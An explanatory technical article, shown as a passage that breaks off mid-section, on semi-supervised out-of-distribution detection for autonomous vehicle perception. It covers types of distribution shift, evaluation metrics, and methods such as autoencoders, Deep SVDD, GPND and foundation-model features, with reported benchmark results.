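# Semi-supervised out-of-distribution detection for autonomous vehicle perception in novel driving scenarios

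## What counts as an unfamiliar driving scene, and what makes a detector semi-supervised?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. In an automated vehicle, the model is usually a neural network in the perception system that takes camera images, or scans from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and identifies the road, cars, pedestrians and signs. Developers train such networks on recorded driving, but no recording contains every road, kind of weather and object that a car will encounter. An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside the network and rates how unfamiliar each input is. When the rating is high, the vehicle can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to a person. Semi-supervised detectors learn to give this rating from few or no labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs,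 which is usually necessary in driving because nobody can list in advance everything that might appear on a road.

### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

Most perception models are closed-set, meaning that they can answer only from a fixed list of classes. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class; a semantic segmentation network gives a class to every pixel. The network computes a raw score fₖ for each class k, and a function called the softmax commonly converts these scores into shares that add up to one:

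pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The largest share is treated as the network's confidence. No share is reserved for unknown objects, so the network has to assign an unknown object to one of the known categories. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) give the example of a driving detector that labels a deer as a pedestrian with high confidence. They attribute the error to the training objective, which rewards the network for correctly identifying cars and pedestrians but ignores anything outside those categories. A detector may also miss an unknown object entirely, such as a dead animal on the road or an object flying towards the car (*Detecting What Matters*, 2025).

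Part of the reason the confidence can be so high is mathematical. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores are a simple linear function, f(x) = Vx + a. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to α. The softmax exponentiates those gaps, so with two classes, widening the gap from 2 to 10 raises the confidence in the higher-scoring class from 88% to 99.995%. Under a mild condition, the confidence in some class therefore tends to 100% in almost every direction away from the data.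 Neither rescaling the softmax nor adding a reject option at the output detects these inputs.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem describes a mechanism but does not predict how a particular network will respond to a particular deer. Some classifiers also behave differently. In networks whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, confidence far from those examples settles near an even split between the classes.

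The simplest OOD detector is a threshold on the perception model's own confidence, and developers still use it. The driving system in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) marks a detected object as potentially unknown when the confidence of its bounding box falls below a set value. This rule catches unknown objects that the object detector scores with low confidence, but it misses a deer labeled as a pedestrian with high confidence and any object that doesn't get a box.

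### Two kinds of shift

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the perception model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The two distributions can differ in conditions, content, or both.

Covariate shift is a change in the appearance of inputs while the meaning of the labels stays put. In the notation of Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, the distribution p(x) of inputs changes and the distribution p(y|x) of labels given an input does not. A car in fog is still a car. Their causes of covariate shift include a camera that starts to blur, more rain than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads that its owner ships to Britain. Semantic shift means that something appears which belongs to none of the trained classes,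 like the deer. (Hodge and colleagues also file under this heading the case where an existing label changes its meaning, as would happen if annotators began to count scooter riders as cyclists.)

Researchers can produce covariate and semantic shifts almost separately. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses Cityscapes, a standard collection of urban street images, as the familiar data. Foggy Cityscapes provides the covariate shift, and Lost and Found, which shows hazards lying on the road in surroundings that match Cityscapes, provides the semantic shift. On a real road, both shifts can occur together, such as when a lost pallet lies on a foggy road.

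They also differ in where they appear in an image. Fog changes nearly every pixel, whereas a pallet changes only a small patch. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a covariate case as one where the input as a whole has near-zero probability under the training data, and a semantic case as one where only some part of it does. An image can therefore be OOD in one region and ID everywhere else, and a detector that gives each frame a single score may miss what a detector that scores each object would catch.

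Researchers in this field define their terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reserves "anomaly" for a rare instance of something known, such as an odd-looking vehicle, and "OOD" for objects of an unknown category. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) uses "anomaly" and "corner case" interchangeably, and Hodge and colleagues group anomaly, novelty and outlier detection under a generalised notion of OOD. The broad usage is more practical here because the methods largely overlap.

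### Outside the training data, or outside the design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including roads, weather and places, in which a driving system is specified to operate. Safety claims hold only inside it. Hodge and colleagues use a set of nested regions to show why "OOD" and "outside the ODD" are different. W is everything the system could possibly encounter. C, inside W, is the ODD. M is the part of C that the trained model covers, and B stands for holes within M, where the model has failed to learn what it should have.

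Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside C because the designers never meant the car to drive where such signs are used. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside C because the specification includes it, but the model may well not cover it, which would put it outside M. B includes any sign that the model failed to learn because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

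Each case calls for a different response. The Chinese sign means that the car has left the area where it was validated to drive, the rare sign calls for more data, and the unlearned sign calls for better training. An OOD detector that models the training data has a fair chance of finding the Chinese sign and some chance of finding the rare one. The unlearned sign, in region B, may look just like the training images because it was among them, so measuring unfamiliarity may do little to find it. Hodge and colleagues count region B as OOD with respect to the model, though its contents are ID by the definition above. They suggest that a separate monitor wrapped around the model can target such inputs, but that monitor has to predict the model's errors rather than detect novelty.

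The opposite mismatch can also occur. A developer might train on footage that includes snow but restrict the service to dry roads. A detector fitted to that footage would not flag a snowstorm, even though the car had left its ODD. An OOD detector therefore cannot replace a direct check on weather and location.

### Levels at which novelty can lie

A novel scenario, in the broad sense, is any driving situation that the training data do not represent, whether the novelty appears in one frame or in how events unfold over several. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts such situations into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect in theory.

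| Level | What is unfamiliar | Driving examples | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values from the sensor itself | Dead pixels; a leaf on the windshield; glare at a tunnel exit | Covariate |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene | Heavy snow; rural roads after purely urban training; left-hand traffic | Covariate |
| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walker | Semantic |
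| Scene | The place or number of known things | A fallen tree across the road; a demonstration | Semantic, for some models |
| Scenario | The course of events over several frames | Joining a freeway for the first time; a person stepping out from behind a trailer | Partly outside perception |

The last column follows Schmidt and colleagues, who mapped the levels onto the two kinds of shift. The scene level fits this mapping awkwardly. For example, a tree is a known object, and a tree in the middle of the road counts as novel only if the model takes an object's position into account. Otherwise, the model handles it like any other tree.

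Breitenstein and colleagues divide scenarios into three types. Risky scenarios resemble past data but could end in a collision, such as overtaking a cyclist. Novel scenarios are new but harmless, such as an open railway crossing, and anomalous scenarios are both new and dangerous. Only novel and anomalous scenarios are OOD, so their "novel scenario" is narrower than the broad sense given above. Danger is also separate from unfamiliarity, since a detector of the unfamiliar should react to the harmless railway crossing but can ignore the risky overtaking. Other sensors need more detail at the bottom of the scale, so *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) has a hardware level for faults such as laser errors or a broken lens and a physical level for effects such as dirt or overexposure.

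Any list of examples has a weakness, because whether a scene is unfamiliar depends on the model's training set. Breitenstein and colleagues give a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level anomaly, but Schmidt and colleagues reply that the conditionally automated systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. For a model trained on traffic-jam data, a jam is ordinary and an empty road might be unfamiliar. Adding an unfamiliar scene to the training set makes it familiar. The levels are useful for describing where to look, but they cannot determine whether a particular scene is OOD for a particular car.

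### Three meanings of "semi-supervised"

In most of machine learning, semi-supervised training combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In anomaly and OOD detection, the term refers to three different arrangements.

| Regime | Training material | Example in driving | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-only training | Data assumed to contain only familiar driving | The perception model's own training images | One-class; unsupervised; now and then supervised |
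| A few labelled anomalies | Mostly normal data and a small set marked as anomalous | Clear-weather lidar scans and some marked as rain-affected | Incomplete-label or weakly supervised learning |
| Labelled ID data with an unlabelled mixture | Labelled familiar data and raw recordings that hold both kinds | Labelled cars and pedestrians with unlabelled driving video | Learning from positive and unlabelled examples |

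In anomaly detection, the oldest meaning of "semi-supervised" is training on normal data alone. *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), defines semi-supervised techniques as those whose training data have labels only for the normal class. Their example is fault detection in spacecraft, where an anomaly would mean an accident, which is hard to model. They use "unsupervised" for methods that need no separate training data and assume that anomalies are rare in the data being examined.

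Ten years later, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, classed normal-only methods as unsupervised and kept "semi-supervised" for methods that can also learn from labelled anomalies. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls the older usage confusing because hardly anyone has data that someone has verified as normal. Most people have unlabelled data and assume that most of it is normal, which is the unsupervised setting. Driving research also uses the terms inconsistently. Keser and colleagues describe a monitor fitted only to ID images as unsupervised, while Hodge and colleagues count training on ID data alone as semi-supervised, along with training on a handful of labels. Breitenstein and colleagues use "supervised" for the training of networks that predict the next video frame from normal footage.

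A method labeled "unsupervised" can also involve a little supervision. Keser and colleagues fit their model of familiar driving without any OOD examples, but then use a few ID and OOD samples to choose the alarm threshold. The name of a method is a poor guide to which data went into which step, which is what matters when reading such studies.

In the second regime, the training data includes a few labelled anomalies. Ruff and colleagues describe it as n unlabelled inputs, mostly normal, and m labelled ones, where each label is +1 for normal or −1 for anomalous, and m is usually far smaller than n. An ordinary classifier is poorly suited to this data because it relies on members of a class resembling one another, and anomalies need not. A bear and a mattress, for example, have in common only that neither belongs to the training classes. *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) illustrates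 this problem with artificial data. The training set had two clusters of normal points and one of anomalies, and the test set added two more clusters of anomalies. A method that described the normal data and used the labels to refine that description beat the alternatives. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, mostly uses "semi-supervised" for this regime, but notes that some semi-supervised models train only on normal samples. Outlier exposure, a closely related approach, takes its anomalies from unrelated image collections.

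The third regime has labelled familiar data and a heap of unlabelled recordings, often called wild data, in which nobody has marked what is unfamiliar. One can write the distribution of the heap as a mixture,

P = (1 − η) P⁺ + η P⁻

where P⁺ is familiar driving, P⁻ is everything else, and η is the unknown fraction that is unfamiliar. The same formula describes a nuisance in normal-only training, where a few anomalies slip into data that the developer took to be clean and distort the boundary around them. Le, Patra and Ben Taieb (2023), in *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators*, call the clean-data assumption impractical and design semi-supervised methods that do without it. In the third regime the unfamiliar fraction becomes a resource, provided that the method can work out roughly where it is.

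In driving, the clean-data assumption matters more for detecting unfamiliar objects than for detecting unfamiliar scenes. Keser and colleagues fit their monitor to the same images used to train the perception model. Whatever those images contain is familiar by definition, so contamination is mostly not a concern for whole scenes. It remains a concern for objects because, as Du and colleagues observe, footage labelled only for cars and pedestrians is also full of billboards, traffic cones and street lights, which are all unknown to a detector with those two classes.

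### Scores, thresholds and what the numbers mean

Nearly all these detectors give each frame, object or pixel an OOD score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. For example, a detector might score ten frames, with higher scores for less familiar scenes. Six frames show ordinary streets and score 10, 15, 20, 30, 35 and 60; the one that scores 60 has a low sun in it. The other four are OOD. A frame with a pallet on the road scores 18, and frames showing rain at night, snow and fog score 70, 80 and 90. The pallet frame scores low because the pallet covers few pixels and barely changes the score for the whole frame.

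With the threshold at 50, the detector catches three of the four OOD frames and raises one false alarm. At 65, the false alarm disappears. Catching the pallet requires lowering the threshold to 18, which also causes false alarms on four of the six ordinary frames. No threshold classifies every frame correctly, and the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the vehicle.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input ranks as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen ID input. The four OOD frames and six ID frames form 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The pallet outranks two ID frames and each of the other three OOD frames outranks all six, which makes 20 correct pairs and an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

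FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%. Its value depends on which class an author calls positive.

If ID is the positive class, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the ordinary frames. With only six frames, that means all of them, so the threshold sits just above 60. The detector then also accepts one of the four OOD frames, the pallet, and FPR95 is 25%. If OOD is the positive class, the detector must flag at least 95% of the OOD frames, which again means all of them. The threshold falls to 18, the detector flags four of the six ordinary frames, and FPR95 is 67%. The detector and the frames are the same in both calculations, and AUROC is 0.83 in both, as long as the direction of the score is reversed along with the positive class.

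Studies of whole images and of objects usually treat ID as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses. Keser and colleagues define it this way, and Du and colleagues likewise describe a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID data and so flags about one familiar object in twenty by design. Segmentation studies usually treat OOD as positive. Shoeb and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when it finds 95% of the OOD pixels. They list 33.2% for the plain softmax-confidence method on a version of Lost and Found, so finding 95% of the obstacle pixels meant flagging about a third of the normal ones. When Du and colleagues report that their method lowered FPR95 by 10.88 percentage points on the driving dataset BDD100K, they mean that fewer unknown objects passed as known. These two results can't be compared directly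 because they measure opposite errors.

Papers also differ on what a high score means. Schmidt and colleagues use high scores for familiar inputs, while Shoeb and colleagues use them for unfamiliar ones. Keser and colleagues define a high score as familiar, but they normalise the output of one of their density models so that high means unfamiliar.

Segmentation brings a further difficulty because obstacles are small. In an image of two million pixels where a lost box covers two thousand, a false positive rate of only 1% flags about twenty thousand normal pixels as unknown, ten times the area of the box. Shoeb and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which accounts for precision, the share of flagged pixels that really are OOD. But AUPRC still favours large objects, so a detector can score very well while missing the smallest obstacles entirely. To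 address this, *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) follows the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark in adding component-level measures, which score each connected patch as one item whatever its size.

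## How can a detector trained only on ordinary driving images recognise a new scene?

A detector trained only on ordinary driving images learns a compact description of them and recognises a new scene by how poorly the scene fits that description. This approach is called normal-only training. The detector might score each new image by how badly it copies the image, or by how far the image lies from a central point. Between about 2017 and 2022, researchers mostly trained such detectors from scratch on normal footage alone. Most current detectors work differently, but many still use the same scores.

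### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. An encoder g turns the image x into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder h turns the code back into an image, x̂ = h(g(x)). Training adjusts both parts until the copies match the originals. It needs no labels, because the target is the input itself. The usual measure of mismatch is the mean squared error over the n pixel values, which also serves as the OOD score:

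s(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

The score depends on compressing the image. In *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, Kratz (2019) built autoencoders for driving scenes that reduce a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 512. A code that short cannot describe an arbitrary image, so the network has to rely on features its training images share, such as a grey road below a bright sky. It should reconstruct a scene without these features poorly, which produces a high error.

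It is hard to decide how much an autoencoder should compress images. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) points out that an autoencoder with no compression learns to copy anything, while one that keeps a single value can do little better than return the average image. A developer who has no unfamiliar images cannot test which level of compression between these extremes is best for detecting them.

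Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trace the idea of checking a network's reliability through reconstruction to a 1993 driving network that rebuilt its own low-resolution input. In 2017, Richter and Roy, in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, ran an autoencoder beside a robot's navigation network so that the robot could act more cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings. According to *Evaluating the Use of Reconstruction Error for Novelty Localization* (2021), they ranked each new image's reconstruction error among the errors on the training images. This ranking makes it possible to set an alarm threshold without any unfamiliar examples. A threshold at the 99th percentile, for instance, flags about one training image in a hundred.

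### Why an autoencoder can copy an unfamiliar scene

Reconstruction error works only if the autoencoder copies unfamiliar scenes badly, and nothing in its training requires that. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) illustrates this with two-dimensional points. Suppose every normal point lies on the diagonal line between (0, 0) and (3, 3). An autoencoder can compress each point to a single number, its position along the line, and rebuild it perfectly. It copies the point (2, 0), which is off the line, as (1, 1), an error of 1 in each coordinate. But the point (100, 100), though far from all the training data, has an error of zero because it lies on the same line when extended, and the error measures only distance from that line.

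Bouman and Heskes prove that every well-trained linear autoencoder has this blind spot. ReLU autoencoders can have it too, because they behave like linear ones far from the training data. The same property makes ReLU classifiers overconfident there.

Bouman and Heskes also looked for such failures in images. One autoencoder, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, rebuilt an artificial shape that resembled none of those digits. Its error on that shape was 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two digits better than any real one. They found these shapes by searching the latent space, so the experiment proves that such images exist but does not estimate how often a camera would record one. Whether the failures occurred also depended on the random starting weights. An autoencoder may therefore seem to work well, but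 a developer with only normal data cannot accurately tell whether it will fail later.

The blend of digits is probably the more relevant failure for driving. Footage of motorways and villages forms separate clusters, and an unfamiliar scene that combines features of both could fall between them and still be easy to rebuild. One remedy makes the decoder work from a stored set of typical codes, but Bouman and Heskes note that this severely reduces the quality of the copies.

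### Deep SVDD

Ruff and colleagues objected that autoencoders learn to compress and not to detect anomalies. Their alternative, deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), has no decoder. A network φ with weights W turns each image into a feature vector, and training pulls the features of all n normal images towards a fixed centre c. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

The first term is the mean squared distance from the centre. The second discourages large weights in each layer l, and λ sets its strength. After training, the score of a new image is its own squared distance:

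s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

If the centre c is at (1, 1), a highway frame with features (1.1, 0.9) scores 0.02, its squared distance from c, and a city frame at (2, 0) scores 2. To bring normal images close to one point, the network has to keep what they have in common and discard what varies, so an image without the common features should land further away. A second version, soft-boundary Deep SVDD, draws a sphere around c and lets a chosen fraction of the training images stay outside it, which is useful when a few training images may be anomalous.

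The network can also satisfy the objective perfectly by mapping every image to c, but then every distance is zero and the detector cannot tell any two images apart. For example, a single layer that computes Wx + b does this if W is zero and b equals c. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that several common design choices allow it. To guard against it, they fix c at the average output of the untrained network and leave out constant terms such as b. They also avoid activation functions that level off at a non-zero value, because a unit stuck at that value acts as a constant.

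A drawback of these precautions is that a network without constant terms may learn poorer features. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two additions to the training objective that allow the network to keep its constant terms. Even without a collapse, *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out, the normal features may fill only part of the sphere, so an unfamiliar image can land in the empty part and pass as normal.

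In the original tests, Deep SVDD did well on simple images but much less well on varied ones. When Ruff and colleagues treated one handwritten digit at a time as normal, its average AUROC was about 0.95. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, its average was about 0.65, against 0.59 for an autoencoder. They also trained Deep SVDD on 780 images of stop signs and tested whether it could find signs that an attacker had subtly altered. Its AUROC was 0.80 and the autoencoder's was 0.79, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

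### ALOCC and GPND

Two other methods from 2018 add adversarial training, in which one network learns to produce convincing images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of these methods, ALOCC. Its first network, an autoencoder R, receives normal images with added noise and learns to return clean copies. The discriminator D learns to tell the originals from the copies.

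The score for a new image is D(R(x)), where a high value means familiar. R should clean up a familiar image and distort an unfamiliar one, making the two easier to separate than the originals. In one of Sabokrou and colleagues' tests on photographs of objects, AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.932 with D(x) to 0.942 with D(R(x)). The result also depends on when training stops. Sabokrou and colleagues stopped when R's copies looked good enough, a criterion they call subjective, and *Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of training as often unstable.

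Generative probabilistic novelty detection (GPND), by Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, estimates how probable an image is under the normal data. All the images that a decoder can produce form a curved surface within the much larger space of possible images. GPND finds the copy of x on this surface and multiplies two quantities:

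p(x) = p∥ · p⊥

The factor p⊥ reflects how common it is for a normal image to lie as far from the surface as x does, so it serves the same purpose as reconstruction error. The factor p∥ reflects how common normal images are near the copy of x on the surface. In the example of the diagonal, the point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error, but p∥ is tiny because no training points lie near it. In principle, GPND can therefore detect unusual images that an autoencoder misses because it reconstructs them well. To make the calculation manageable, Pidhorskyi and colleagues treat the surface as flat around the copy and assume that the two factors are independent. They use one discriminator to keep the latent codes close to a normal distribution and another to keep the decoded images realistic.

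### A test on simulated and real roads

All three methods had worked well on small pictures of digits or objects. Kratz adapted them to whole driving scenes in a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and tested them on unseen weather and an unseen landscape.

The simpler dataset came from Pro-SiVIC, a driving simulator. Its normal images showed a highway in sunshine, and its unfamiliar ones showed either the same highway in fog or a sunny city. The other dataset, Dr(eye)ve, has 74 five-minute videos from a camera on a real car. Its normal images showed sunny highways and countryside, and its unfamiliar ones showed rain or a sunny downtown. Each detector trained on 6,000 to 7,000 normal images. Every test had equal numbers of normal and unfamiliar images, with the unfamiliar ones as the positive class, so random guessing scores about 0.5 on both AUROC and AUPRC. Kratz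 also recorded the reconstruction error of the autoencoder inside each method. The table gives AUROC first and AUPRC second.

| Score | Simulated fog | Real rain | Simulated city | Real downtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOCC, D(R(x)) | 0.998 / 0.999 | 0.498 / 0.748 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.507 / 0.741 |
| ALOCC, reconstruction error | 0.330 / 0.443 | 0.560 / 0.519 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.705 / 0.641 |
| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 0.970 / 0.904 | 0.808 / 0.747 | 0.994 / 0.992 | 0.781 / 0.679 |
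| Deep SVDD, one-class | 0.977 / 0.926 | 0.807 / 0.747 | 0.992 / 0.990 | 0.781 / 0.680 |
| Deep SVDD's autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.969 / 0.906 | 0.748 / 0.671 | 0.997 / 0.996 | 0.948 / 0.921 |
| GPND, p(x) | 0.955 / 0.954 | 0.427 / 0.434 | 0.021 / 0.308 | 0.385 / 0.434 |
| GPND, reconstruction error | 0.516 / 0.531 | 0.514 / 0.499 | 0.543 / 0.530 | 0.486 / 0.497 |

On the simulated highway, ALOCC and Deep SVDD reliably detected both fog and city scenes. GPND detected the fog but scored almost every city image as more normal than the highway images it had trained on. Reversing its score would raise the AUROC for the city to 0.979 but lower the AUROC for fog to 0.045. A developer with no unfamiliar examples to test on would not discover this failure.

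Other models that estimate the probability of images have a similar fault. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) warns that such probabilities alone cannot identify inputs that resemble the training data. According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the unfamiliar images that receive high probabilities are often simpler than the training images. But city images are not obviously simpler than highway images, so GPND may have failed for another reason.

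All three methods separated the scenes less well on real roads. ALOCC dropped to chance because it gave nearly every image the same score. Its above-chance AUPRC of about 0.75 is probably an artefact. If all the scores are equal, the precision-recall curve has only two end points, with precision falling from 1 to 0.5, and a straight line between them encloses an area of 0.75. GPND did slightly worse than chance. Deep SVDD was the best method for rain, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it still ranked about one pair of images in five the wrong way round.

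Plain reconstruction error gave the best result for the real downtown. The autoencoder that supplied Deep SVDD's starting weights reached an AUROC of 0.948, and further training towards a centre reduced this to 0.781. Reconstruction error may have worked well because a downtown street contains more fine detail than a country road and is harder to reconstruct for that reason alone. Fog hides detail, which might also explain why ALOCC's autoencoder reconstructed foggy images better than clear ones in about two thirds of pairs. But Deep SVDD's autoencoder detected the same fog with an AUROC of 0.969, so the result also depends heavily on how the autoencoder was trained.

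Kratz chose the size of the networks by testing ALOCC on 100 images and used the same sizes for the other methods, so some of the poor results in this comparison may reflect tuning. The real-road figures may also be too favourable. The normal images were sampled five times a second from five videos and divided at random between training and testing, so many test images were recorded a fraction of a second from a training image. The rain and downtown images came from other videos. A detector could therefore do well partly by recognising the five drives, which would not help in use, where even ordinary frames would come from a new drive.

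### Why variety makes the task harder

Kratz attributes the gap between the two datasets mainly to variety. The simulated images came from one run along a highway, while the real ones came from different drives in different places. Kratz also considered a third dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD100K), with 100,000 drives, but left it out after initial tests suggested that it would be even harder.

Suppose, for example, that a detector relies on one feature, the share of the image that buildings fill. On a single highway, that share might range from 2% to 6%, with a centre at 4%. Normal images are then at most 2 points from the centre, while a city street at 40% is 36 points away. If the training footage also includes villages and suburbs, the range might be 2% to 34%, with a centre at 18%. An ordinary highway image can now be 16 points from the centre, and the city street is only 22 points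 away. The gap in which a threshold could separate them has shrunk from 34 points to 6.

A more varied training set improves the perception model but makes an autoencoder less sensitive to new scenes. To copy many kinds of road, the decoder has to learn general components such as edges, walls and patches of sky, and it can combine these to reproduce scenes that were never in the training footage.

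### Learning to tell every image apart

Ranjbar and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chalmers, took on BDD100K with a different way of learning features. Their network learns by instance discrimination, in which every training image is a class of its own and the network has to identify which image it is looking at. The network turns each image into a vector v of 128 numbers and scales it to length one, so that all the vectors lie on a sphere. The probability that v belongs to image i is

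P(i | v) = exp(vᵢ·v / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·v / τ)

where vᵢ·v measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and τ controls how tightly the features cluster. Images that look alike tend to end up close together, although nobody has labelled them. The task also guards against the collapse that threatens Deep SVDD. If all the images had the same vector, the network could only guess among them, which is a poor solution to this task.

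The next step is to fit a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere, to the training vectors. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·v), where μ is the average direction and κ describes how tightly the vectors gather around it. An image is treated as unfamiliar if its density is low. For vectors of length one, ‖v − μ‖² = 2 − 2μ·v, so ranking images by density is the same as ranking them by distance from μ. The score is therefore close to that of Deep SVDD, and the two methods differ mainly in how the network learns its features. This difference raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.77, from 0.65 for Deep SVDD.

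For the driving test, Ranjbar and colleagues trained the monitor on 12,454 daytime images taken in clear weather. They compared it with an autoencoder on images of other conditions.

| Unfamiliar condition | Test images | Autoencoder, AUROC | Von Mises-Fisher monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in daytime | 396 | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dusk or dawn | 778 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Night | 3,929 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
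| All three | 5,103 | 0.750 | 0.783 |

The monitor was better in every condition, most clearly in rain. The combined figure mainly reflects night, which supplied 77% of the unfamiliar images and was the easiest condition to detect. In a separate test, the training images contained no pedestrians, and the monitor had to pick out images with pedestrians. It reached 0.726, and 0.792 when it also received neighbouring frames and the driver's actions. Drivers tend to behave differently around pedestrians, so their actions carry information about the scene.

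None of these scores would be reliable enough to use as an alarm, but part of the error comes from the test. Some images labelled as rainy look like clear daytime, some labelled as clear look like dusk, and a few labels are plainly wrong. Ranjbar and colleagues argue that no detector could separate such overlapping conditions as well as it separates cats from aeroplanes. They also trained the monitor on the full range of BDD100K and looked at the images it scored as least familiar. These included blurred and discoloured frames, reflections, roadworks and a construction crane, but also unusually shaped clouds, which don't affect how a car should drive.

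### What later detectors changed

Later work kept the scores but mostly stopped learning the features from raw normal footage. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021), for example, starts with networks already trained on large general image collections. A monitor can also use the features that the driving model already computes. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fits a mixture of dozens of Gaussian clusters to these features, so the features of varied normal driving no longer have to gather around a single centre.

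Reconstruction error is now also measured on features rather than pixels. In robot planning, *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) applies it to the internal features of a model that predicts what the robot will encounter. Reconstructing pixels had worked well for fixed surveillance cameras, but *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) notes that it often does worse from a moving car, where the whole view keeps changing. That system uses separate detectors for the scene, for interactions between objects and for the behaviour of each object. A year after Deep SVDD, *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* introduced Deep SAD, a version that can learn from labelled anomalies.

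## Do features from large pretrained vision models separate scenes better?

Features from large pretrained vision models generally separate unfamiliar driving scenes from ordinary ones better than features learned from driving footage alone. The size of the advantage depends on what is unfamiliar and on the method that turns the features into a score. These models, also called vision foundation models, learn from large and varied image collections, so their features can reflect differences that training only on ordinary streets does not require a network to learn.

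Keser and colleagues tested 19 such models as monitors for whole driving scenes. They used only each model's image encoder, which turns an image into a vector, typically of 512 to 1,536 numbers, and they did not train it further. A second model learns the density of the vectors from the Cityscapes training images, or how common vectors are in each part of the space, and scores a new frame by how well its vector fits that density. The monitor needs no access to the perception network, whose internals a supplier may keep secret.

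The encoders come from four families. OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. Meta trained DINO without labels on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and DINOv2 on a larger collection of 142 million images. Grounding DINO detects objects named in a text prompt. Its encoder is a Swin Transformer, which processes an image at several scales. Keser and colleagues used a base version (SwinB) and a smaller one (SwinT).

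### Four ways to score a vector

The simplest score is the cosine similarity between the new frame's vector f and the mean f̄ of the training vectors:

c(x) = f·f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and a high value means the scene is treated as familiar. Suppose the mean is (3, 4) and an ordinary street has the vector (4, 3). Their dot product is 24 and both have length 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A snowy street at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.6. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change its score.

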